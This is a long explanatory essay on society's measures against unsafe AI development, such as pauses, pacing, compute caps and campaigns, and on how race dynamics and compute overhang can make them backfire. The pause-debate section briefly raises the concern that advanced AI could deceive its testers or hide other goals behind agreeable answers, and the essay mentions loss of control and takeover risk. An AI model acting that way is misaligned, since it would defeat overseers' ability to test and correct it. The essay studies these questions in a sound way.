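# Measures that society can take against unsafe AI development, and how they can backfire

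## What the measures are and what it means for one to backfire

Measures against unsafe AI development are steps that governments, investors, researchers, companies and the public take to slow, redirect or stop work on AI systems that could do serious harm. Most target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Proposals range from keeping research results secret to banning certain training runs by law. Even people who agree about the danger disagree about the measures, because some may increase that danger.

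A frontier developer needs money, skilled researchers, ideas, data and compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment with AI models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises an expert review that attributes recent progress to more compute, better algorithms and larger, cleaner datasets. According to the review, the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that make up training). AI models are also becoming an input, since developers use them to write code and run experiments for the next generation. Using AI systems to build their own more capable successors is called recursive self-improvement.

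That prospect is the main reason people inside the industry now want the option to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks. He also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that refusing to build it might leave it to authoritarian powers, so on his account even a successful delay has drawbacks.

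### Slowing, pausing and pacing

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) uses "slowing" to mean three things. The first is a general drop in the speed of AI progress, for example because funding falls. The second is a shift of people and money away from the work that leads most directly to dangerous outcomes. The third is a halt to whole categories of work until people are strongly confident that they are safe, which might last forever if a system is intrinsically unsafe.

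These aims require different amounts of knowledge. Grace argues that poorly informed regulators can slow a broad field well enough, because there are many more ways to obstruct something than to make it work. Her argument applies best to a general slowdown. Shifting effort away from risky work requires someone who can tell it from harmless work, and halting development until safety is shown requires a safety test that a determined company cannot game.

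A pause is a complete stop to a defined kind of AI work, for a stated time or until some condition holds. Pacing means controlling when developers build models above a given capability, while other work continues. Amodei insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In practice, the difference between the two is small. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would let regulators block the training of models that cross a capability threshold without matching gains in safety. For the developer, such an order would be a pause on training that model.

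Slowing AI development was long an unwelcome subject among the people most worried about AI. In 2022, Grace described a near-taboo on it, at least in her own corner of the field, where "don't speed AI up" was a popular rule but "slow it down" was not. Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because people could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the day. By September 2026 he was asking for a slower pace himself, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest developers had endorsed one within nine hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders then proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

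Part of the old reluctance came from a belief that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Grace answered by listing technologies that concern about safety or ethics appears to have held back: nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Early researchers in recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, organised their own moratorium and then drew up rules that prohibited some experiments. Countries barely pursue the genetic modification of humans, even though it might make them more competitive and Grace knew of no explicit agreement among them to avoid it. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Even minor obstacles can delay a technology by years. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial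 illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

These cases show that useful technologies do not always arrive as fast as they could, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Grace guessed the technologies' economic value rather than measuring it. She also picked cases in which restraint had happened, so the list does not show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Few of the technologies offered rival companies the quick commercial return that AI does.

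### The range of measures

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* (2023) groups many possible interventions by the input each would take away from a developer. Grace had earlier listed actions ranging from declining to work on AI to redesigning scientific journals. Together, the two lists cover most of what people now propose. Both writers were collecting options, not recommending them, and Stein-Perlman warns that he does not necessarily endorse what he lists.

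| Measure | Who can take it | Input or decision it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding research results or trained models | Researchers, journals, frontier developers, governments | Ideas |
| Refusing to do risky work, alone or as a group | Researchers and other employees | Talent |
| Changing visa and immigration rules | Governments | Talent |
| Moving grants from risky research to safer research | Foundations, public funders | Money, and the choice of research topic |
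| Taxing AI products or making developers liable for harm | Legislatures, courts | Money, and the decision to release a model |
| Selling shares or pressing company boards | Investors, including index funds | Money, and company policy |
| Tracking chips, controlling exports, limiting large training runs | Governments, chip makers, data-centre owners | Compute |
| Buying up chips to raise their price | Any buyer with enough money | Compute |
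| Restricting training on private or copyrighted material | Legislatures, owners of data | Data |
| Limiting the use of AI models in AI research | Frontier developers, regulators | Research tools |
| Agreeing on tests and on conditions for stopping | Frontier developers, outside evaluators | The decision to train or release a model |
| Imposing a pause or a capability limit by law | Legislatures, regulators | The decision to train or release a model |
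| Demonstrating dangers, writing letters, protesting | Scientists, campaigners, the public | Opinion, and through it job choices, company policy and law |

The middle column matters because a step that is easy for a government may be impossible for a foundation. Stein-Perlman notes that lists of this kind leave open who is supposed to act. Some measures can also work either for or against slowing AI development. He suggests encouraging AI researchers to emigrate from China, which would slow Chinese developers but could speed up the developers that hired them. He also lists antitrust law "or its absence" as a government lever. Strict enforcement can prevent companies from agreeing to slow down together, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

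### Backfire, failure and excessive cost

A measure backfires when it leaves the risk higher than it would have been without the measure. Nobody can observe that alternative, and comparing the risk before and after the measure began is not enough. If models keep growing more capable, the risk can rise after a law passes even though the law may have helped. A calm period doesn't show that a measure worked either, because its effects can continue after it ends.

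The blogger Scott Alexander argued, in an objection that Grace summarises, that criticism of AI companies can backfire because it will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful of them, and reckless ones will get to powerful AI first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 60% chance of building a dangerous system first, with a 5% chance of disaster if it does, while a careless rival has a 40% chance of being first and a 20% chance of disaster. The total risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%, or 11%. If a campaign then persuades researchers to leave the careful company, and its chance of being first drops to 30%, the total risk rises to 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20%, or 15.5%. The campaign has backfired even though it slowed the company it targeted.

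But suppose the same campaign also allows time for safety research that the careless developer adopts, and this cuts that developer's chance of disaster from 20% to 12%. The total then falls to 9.9%, below the baseline. It would equal the baseline if the careless developer's chance were about 13.6%. Arguing that a measure backfires therefore requires a claim about how large its effects are, as well as whether each one raises or lowers the risk.

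A measure fails, rather than backfires, when it leaves the risk about where it would have been. The September 2026 calls for a slower pace have so far failed in this sense, if their aim was legislation. An Axios article that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported no new laws eleven weeks later. A useless rule can still do damage indirectly by taking the place of a better one. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* quotes the International AI Safety Report, which warns that acting too early risks "entrenching ineffective interventions" and that waiting for conclusive data could leave society exposed.

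A measure can also reduce the risk it targets but do more harm than good overall. A possible example from Grace's list is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban protected volunteers from the dangers of an experimental vaccine, but strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. We don't know how many deaths an earlier vaccine would have prevented, but preventing even a small fraction of that toll would outweigh a great deal of harm in trials.

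Whether such a case counts as an excessive side effect or as backfire depends on which risk the measure was meant to reduce. Someone who wanted the ban to reduce illness in general would say that it backfired. The same difficulty arises with AI. Nick Beckstead argued in a 2015 passage, quoted by Grace, that faster progress in AI could reduce humanity's total exposure to extreme risks, because advanced AI might help to overcome the other risks. If slowing AI makes AI safer but leaves the world exposed for longer to, say, engineered pandemics, the added exposure is a harmful side effect. A measure backfires, in the sense that matters for judging these measures, when it raises the risk from AI itself.

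### Four questions about any measure

Whether a measure helps or backfires depends largely on which developers it slows, what response it provokes, and what happens when it ends.

A measure may slow a different group from the one it targets. According to Ya Libnan, David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposed legislation "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. If he were right, a law written for the biggest developers would mainly hold back their smaller competitors. Diario TI reports that Amodei would apply the law only to frontier developers. This partly answers the complaint, but a small company that reached the frontier would still face the costs.

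Developers that a measure doesn't slow will keep advancing, and how much this matters depends on how far they are from the leader. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that when Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay very substantial because American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Much of the disagreement over pauses is about whom they cover, since a person can consistently reject a pause by Americans alone and support a universal one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), takes Amodei's objection about authoritarian states to concern a pause by Americans that China does not join. He asks Amodei to say outright whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties.

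Most measures end or weaken over time. Grace expected that even huge efforts might gain only a couple of years, but thought this could be worthwhile because safety research continues, relations between governments change, and public opinion can move fast. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. But resources such as chips and unpublished ideas also accumulate during a delay, and developers can use them as soon as it ends.

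The hardest thing to foresee is how others will respond to a measure. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called pacing a "Cold War tactic" after the September 2026 statements. That criticism does not establish that Chinese developers sped up. Markets respond too. Stein-Perlman's idea of buying chips to make them scarce would raise prices in the short run, and high prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes's fear that a push for regulation would turn AI researchers against the people working on safety. She replied that many AI researchers share the concern about safety and don't want to endanger the world. Caution can also spread without a treaty, as it did with human genetic modification, when people in different places reach similar conclusions or copy one another's norms.

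The answers to all four questions are matters of degree, and Grace suspected that people discussing AI risk handle degrees badly. She wrote that they treat any nonzero force as if it were unlimited, and then treat whatever opposes it as nothing. They dismiss a delay because it cannot last forever, a regulation because it misses one dangerous project, and any finite penalty because they suppose the economic incentive to build is unstoppable. She conceded that this diagnosis might be unfair. Supporters of slowing AI can make the same mistake when they assume that a rival must gain negligibly from someone else's restraint because the rival is currently behind. A rule that stops eight out of ten dangerous projects has some effect, and the size of that effect depends on what the other two do with the researchers, chips and customers that the eight give up.

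## How competition between developers can turn a precaution into a risk

Precautions take time, and in a race that time helps a developer's rivals. Economists and political scientists have modeled this trade-off mathematically. The numbers in their models are illustrations, not estimates of the real danger, but the models show under which assumptions a precaution increases risk.

### How a lead pays for safety

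Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and the others never finish, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

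A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. To overtake, the follower must make up the gap by skimping, so its own safety has to be just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking therefore pays when

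s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can set its safety level as high as Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity, without tempting the follower to overtake. Since safety can't exceed 1, a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity takes every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

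The risk of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e. With full enmity, the risk is 70% at a lead of 0.3 and 90% at a lead of 0.1. Better relations between rivals help less when the race is close. Halving the enmity lowers the risk from 70% to 40% at a lead of 0.3, but only from 90% to 80% at a lead of 0.1.

This is a precise version of the argument that slowing a careful developer backfires. A lawsuit, protest or rule that delays only the leader reduces Δ, so the leader takes fewer precautions. A rule that delays both teams equally doesn't change Δ or the risk, and one that delays only the follower makes the leader more careful.

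In the model, delay has no benefit of its own, because nobody learns anything about safety while waiting. The leader also uses its whole lead for precautions, because finishing by a wide margin is no better than finishing by a narrow one. A real company can instead use a lead to win customers or get further ahead. If it does, shrinking the lead reduces safety by less than the formula implies.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. They do not work out what happens if the leader commits to full safety whatever the other team does, but the result follows from their rules. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the follower can now win with a safety level just under 0.7, so the leader loses the race but the risk of disaster drops from 70% to 30%. With a lead of 0.6, the same commitment backfires and the risk rises from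 40% to 60%. That leader could have been fairly careful and still won, whereas the follower has to give up much of its safety to pass it.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues study the effect of information by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams with full enmity and µ = 2, the model's formulas give a risk of zero when neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public.

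A team that doesn't know either team's capabilities must pick one level of safety for every situation. Lowering that level a little seldom changes who wins but makes each of the team's wins more dangerous, so in this example both teams choose full safety. Once capabilities are public, if the teams turn out to be close in capability, they behave as in the formula above, and the leader gives up most of its precautions. If they are far apart, they stay as safe as they would have been without the information.

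In this model, it is always safest if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But letting each team know only its own capability is not always safer than making all capabilities public. If enmity and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when the information is public.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy makes restraint harder. They model two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. The danger grows with the distance between the more capable firm and that threshold. If capabilities stay hidden until release, a firm that speeds up after a period of slow development can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes speeding up more attractive.

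The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can also use it to make their own restraint depend on the other's. Real companies are closer to the second case because they make many decisions over several years. So openness about what each developer has built is more likely to help than harm developers trying to slow down together.

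### More developers, and more resources for each

Adding competitors usually makes things worse in Armstrong's model. In the example where nobody knows any capabilities, two teams take every precaution, but five choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% risk. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and one of five equal teams wins only a fifth of the time. (If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.)

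Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion using a model in which firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

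The paper also identifies a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet firms still race. An example with invented numbers shows how that can be rational. Suppose that any firm's AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, while success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the rest. The expected value of being first is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. If a rival is first, it is −60. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects somebody to build it would still rather be first. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work, presents this as an explanation of why company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it.

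The effect of extra resources on safety depends on the same critical market size. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms can do more work on safety as well as speed. Above the critical size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. So a limit on computing power could backfire if it applied to a few large developers that would have used part of the extra capacity for safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the ones that remain. The case for doing so depends on where the critical size lies in practice, which can't be established from theory alone. Faster arrival also leaves governments less time to prepare, even if the AGI is safer.

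Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful that one firm acting alone could get its competitors to slow down by making a believable commitment to move slowly and spend more on safety. They also think that a publicly funded project with safety as its priority could make private firms more cautious.

Gan (2026) is less hopeful in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, when one developer slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, and their response depends on how the prize is shared. A rule that binds everyone achieves much more. In his illustration, three competing developers take 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to building AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%.

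The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his example, developers race mainly because they want to beat their rivals. They are also impatient, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, but these two motives are far too weak to explain the pace. On their own, they would make a developer refuse a month's delay only if it reduced cumulative hazard by less than 0.75 percentage points, and a month's delay actually reduces it by 8.3 points. This conclusion depends partly on the assumed pace, because Gan sets the strength of the rivalry at whatever level makes developers race that fast. If the true pace were slower, he would need less rivalry to explain it.

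### When safer technology leads to more risk

Even research that makes AI safer can backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, studies two states that compete to use a risky military technology while gradually learning more about it. At any point, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has learned enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

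In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. When each use of the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, both states wait until the laggard catches up, and then use only the weaker version. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader starts using the weaker version while the laggard still waits, and both use the most powerful version if they draw level. Below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version available. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21% to 19% can therefore raise the total chance of disaster, because the states use the technology sooner and in a more dangerous form, a response that researchers call risk compensation.

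Larger safety improvements do help, because once both sides use the most powerful version at every stage, making it safer can only reduce the danger. Rivals with high enmity reach that point at a higher level of risk. The warning applies to rivals that are holding something back because it is too dangerous, not to a developer that already releases the strongest model it can build.

Stafford and colleagues also find an exception to the rule that a smaller lead means less caution. A laggard that badly wants to win may use its technology before understanding it, if the technology is good enough to give it a chance. In one of their examples, this carries an 11% risk of disaster, while the same state could get the same performance with a 1% risk after catching up. In such cases, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard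 waits, and the danger rises as it catches up.

Stafford and colleagues disagree with Armstrong and colleagues because the two groups make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the leader always wins, so only its precautions matter. Stafford and colleagues assume that the laggard can act first and harm everyone. Whether shrinking a lead makes the world less safe therefore depends on how desperate the laggard is and how much damage it could do with what it already has. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to justify helping one side or hindering the other. Reducing enmity is a safer choice, because in their model it never raises the lowest achievable risk.

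### Whether AI development is an arms race

Armstrong's and Stafford's models both end when somebody wins. People who expect AI development to work this way usually point to recursive self-improvement, which could let a developer turn a short lead into a permanent one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind for good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes him as an example of the view it opposes.

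If several developers can prosper side by side, a rival's success harms a developer less, which is the same as lower enmity in Armstrong's model. But firms can race even without a final prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no such prize, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and the firms still race if the danger is low enough.

How the players see the danger matters more. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither built. Grace argues that this stops being true once AI endangers the people who build it. In her example, a side loses 1 by building and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone. If either side builds, there is some chance that both lose 10 in a catastrophe instead. At a 50% chance of catastrophe, the average results are as follows, with side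 A's result first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each side now does best by copying the other. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by building. If B builds, A gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but each is tempted to settle for a rabbit alone. With Grace's payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is below 45% and a stag hunt between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither side would build even if the other did.

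Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern in their more detailed model. When the danger is low, firms always race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can persist, and at high levels racing cannot. The firms in the model care only about their own lost profits, so concern for anyone else would make restraint even easier.

The thresholds depend on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good it is to win. In the forum post's version, winning has value W, a catastrophe does harm D, and q is the chance of a catastrophe. Building while the other side holds back is worthwhile only if (1 − q)W > qD, so mutual restraint is stable when q is above W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more.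 A commenter on the post points out that a leader who expects AI to extend his own life might value winning much more, which would raise the threshold.

Grace compares the situation to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because almost nobody has any reason to do it. If building a certain kind of AI would probably kill its builders, spreading good information might be enough to stop most of them. But this can fail if even one developer is sceptical. Suppose that one side in her game puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 50%. The sceptical side builds whatever the other side does, and the worried side, expecting this, does better to build as well.

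Shared beliefs are not quite enough either. Even if both sides put the chance at 50%, Grace's payoffs make holding back worthwhile only for a side that is more than 80% sure the other will do the same. The forum post quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of proposals to stop AI development, who says that AI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act, so if a rival succeeds in secret, it is too late to retaliate. The author replies, correctly, that the harm from losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But greater harm does mean that each side needs more assurance before it holds back.

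In one of Grace's examples, going slowly is best even though the rival is certain to race. The rival spends nothing on safety, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of each side's safety work also protects the other. A side that devotes itself entirely to safety cuts its chance of winning from 50% to zero, but it makes the rival's AI half as safe as it could be, which is worth more than the lost chance. This result depends on the rival using the safety work. Grace says that her models are probably not very good and that small changes in them can reverse the advice.

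Other analysts expect the pressure to race to continue. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled international competition over AGI, and its results suggest that incentives will keep favouring faster development. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that repeated rounds make the rivalry worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the threat of future racing can give firms a reason to hold back now.

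Public statements cannot establish whether developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing in either game, so the leaders who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 would have had reason to do so in both. The test is whether a developer holds back once it can see that its rivals are doing so, as it would in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks shows that a company will sometimes wait without that assurance, but a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of what it would do if waiting meant losing its lead.

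## Whether a delay is followed by a faster catch-up

While developers hold back, chip makers keep producing faster chips and researchers keep finding better ways to train models. This builds up unused capacity, called an overhang. If developers can use all of it as soon as the delay ends, AI may jump ahead instead of advancing steadily, and the delay will have gained little time.

For a delay to backfire like this, four things have to be true. Chips and ideas must keep improving during the delay. The limit must end abruptly. Developers must be able to use those improvements quickly to build stronger models. And a sudden jump must be more dangerous than the same progress spread over a longer period, by enough to outweigh whatever people learned about safety during the delay.

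### How much capacity builds up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Suppose this growth comes entirely from more and better chips, and a government caps training runs at today's largest size for one year. If developers keep buying chips, by the end of the year they can do a run five times as large as the cap allows. If the government also stops them from buying chips, they end the year with the same chips they had at the start.

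Better algorithms add to this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, so a training run of a given size achieves what would have taken 3.5 times the compute a year earlier. If all training is halted, unused algorithms accumulate along with the chips, whereas a cap on the size of runs lets developers use new algorithms as they find them.

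The table gives the effective compute of the largest run, meaning the compute it would have needed with today's algorithms. Today's largest run is set to 1. The figures are calculated from the two growth rates and are not forecasts.

| One-year measure | Just before it ends | Possible once it ends | Jump, in months of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Cap on the size of training runs | 3.5 | 17.5 | 6.7 |
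| Same cap, and no chip purchases | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Halt to all training | 1 | 17.5 | 12 |
| Halt to all training, and no chip purchases | 1 | 3.5 | 5.3 |

A developer that trains a new top model twice a year already advances in steps of about six months, so the jump after a one-year cap would not be much larger than usual. But if developers kept buying chips at the same rate during a five-year cap, they could then do a training run 3,125 times as large as the cap allowed.

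The rows without chip purchases are slightly too favourable, because the chips on sale improve during the year. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, expects computing power per dollar to keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, which is an increase of 32% a year, or 16-fold in ten years. Developers could also save their chip budgets and place very large orders when the freeze ended, although factories would take time to fill them.

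In other respects the table probably overstates the overhang. It assumes that algorithms improve at full speed whatever happens to compute, but researchers need compute for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The model assumes that software alone cannot drive an acceleration, so we can infer little from it about recursive self-improvement.

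A long slowdown may also slow improvements in chips. Felipe Calero (2026) argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that chip makers improve largely through practice and large-scale production, so several years of weaker demand would slow their progress. A six-month pause would be too short to do this. The industry is already short of compute, and demand might still exceed supply during a slowdown, leaving few chips idle. Calero is not confident about any of this, because it depends on how much chip makers and data-centre owners would cut investment.

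### Whether the limit ends suddenly

A limit on AI training does not lead to a faster catch-up while it stays in force and nobody can evade it, however much unused capacity builds up. Zach Stein-Perlman makes this point in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). He adds that a cap on training could end overnight if it expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it for fear that a rival country was pulling ahead. He considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable.

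The overhang makes a limit harder to keep. As chips and algorithms improve, reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper, so more people can break the rule, and each would gain more by doing so. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates the effect for two countries that agree to pause when one is six months behind the other. If the country that is behind cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, which has paused. If it cheated after both had kept the agreement for 24 months, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have much more compute. The gap in capability would be the same, but the leader would have about half as long to notice and respond.

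In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and a verified commitment by both sides to do safety research delays it to 25.5. He chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact figures mean little. But an agreement that becomes harder to sustain over time is a problem for anyone who wants a long pause with no limit on chips, because the pause would be most likely to collapse when the overhang was largest.

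### Whether developers can catch up at once

After a pause, developers might catch up to where they would have been without it, or they might resume at their old rate and stay behind permanently. In the example of a one-year cap with no limit on chips, the largest training run a year after the cap ended would use 25 times today's compute if developers caught up fully and 5 times if they resumed at their old rate. Stein-Perlman expects the outcome to fall between the two but doesn't know where.

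He gives several reasons why developers would not catch up completely. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a developer that had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Stronger models also bring in revenue, investors and researchers, produce useful data, and speed up research directly, so a developer that waits loses some of each of these benefits.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a delay growing compute alone could make up. It uses the 18-month scenario from Gan's racing model and assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Its formulas imply that a 12-month pause at the start would delay the end of the scenario by only about five months. The second half of the rise in capability, which contains most of the danger, would take 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

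### Whether a jump is more dangerous

Engineers seldom get a complex system right on the first attempt. Belrose argues that AI developers likewise need to observe a model's behaviour, correct it, and check the result before they build a much stronger one. When progress is gradual, they can also use well-tested models to help align the next ones. A sudden jump leaves little time for either of these, and she believes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such jumps.

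In Gan's model, by contrast, a 12-month pause at the start of the scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if safety research achieves nothing. The early model that stays in use during the pause is not very dangerous, and developers have more compute afterwards, so they spend less time at the dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the model in use during the pause is dangerous by then.

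This result depends on the model's assumption that each gain in capability is equally dangerous whether developers make it in a day or a month. Belrose would reject that assumption, and Gan acknowledges that if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up could add risk. The model therefore cannot show whether a jump is worse than steady progress, and no experiment has measured this.

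### The AI Pause Debate

Belrose wrote her essay for a debate that Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted in 2023. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible and whether it would help. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten, sorts their views into five positions.

A well-known open letter that year called for the simple pause, asking companies to go six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The organisers found nobody to defend it. Most people thought that companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause would do little except build up an overhang and shrink careful developers' lead.

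Supporters of a surgical pause would wait until just before AI became dangerous, then stop for as long as the leaders could keep their lead. A regulatory pause would last until an agency could test new models. Others wanted a total stop because they expected advanced AI to deceive its testers or to be too dangerous even to test. Belrose and others wanted no pause.

Belrose compared the pause that campaigners imagined with the one that governments would probably adopt. She expected the governments' version to leave out some countries and all chip development, and to end after a political fight rather than on a careful schedule. She also thought it would limit alignment researchers to models they could already align fairly well. In her view, even a global pause would do more harm than good, because enforcing it would require powers that could lead to permanent tyranny.

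Several participants challenged Belrose. David Manheim pointed to the bans on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals, and argued that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes doubted that well-behaved models were good news, since a model could say what people wanted to hear while having other goals. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, one critic defended a pause as a stop-gap until stronger international rules were ready. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stop-gap does not ensure that anything follows it, and asked whether it would be worse than no pause if nothing did.

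The overhang argument was most convincing against the six-month pause, which nobody was defending. Holly Elmore, who organised protests against AI companies, told Alexander that campaigners mostly wanted a long pause, one lasting until alignment research succeeded or effective regulation was in place. Matthew Barnett's objection also applied to a long pause, which he feared would either collapse and release a large overhang or need increasingly harsh enforcement to survive.

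Manheim concluded afterwards that the participants differed mainly in their predictions, not their values. Those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and those who expected it to be hard supported one. Alexander was willing to consider a surgical or regulatory pause, but would consider a strong one only if other countries joined.

### Whether late months are worth more than early ones

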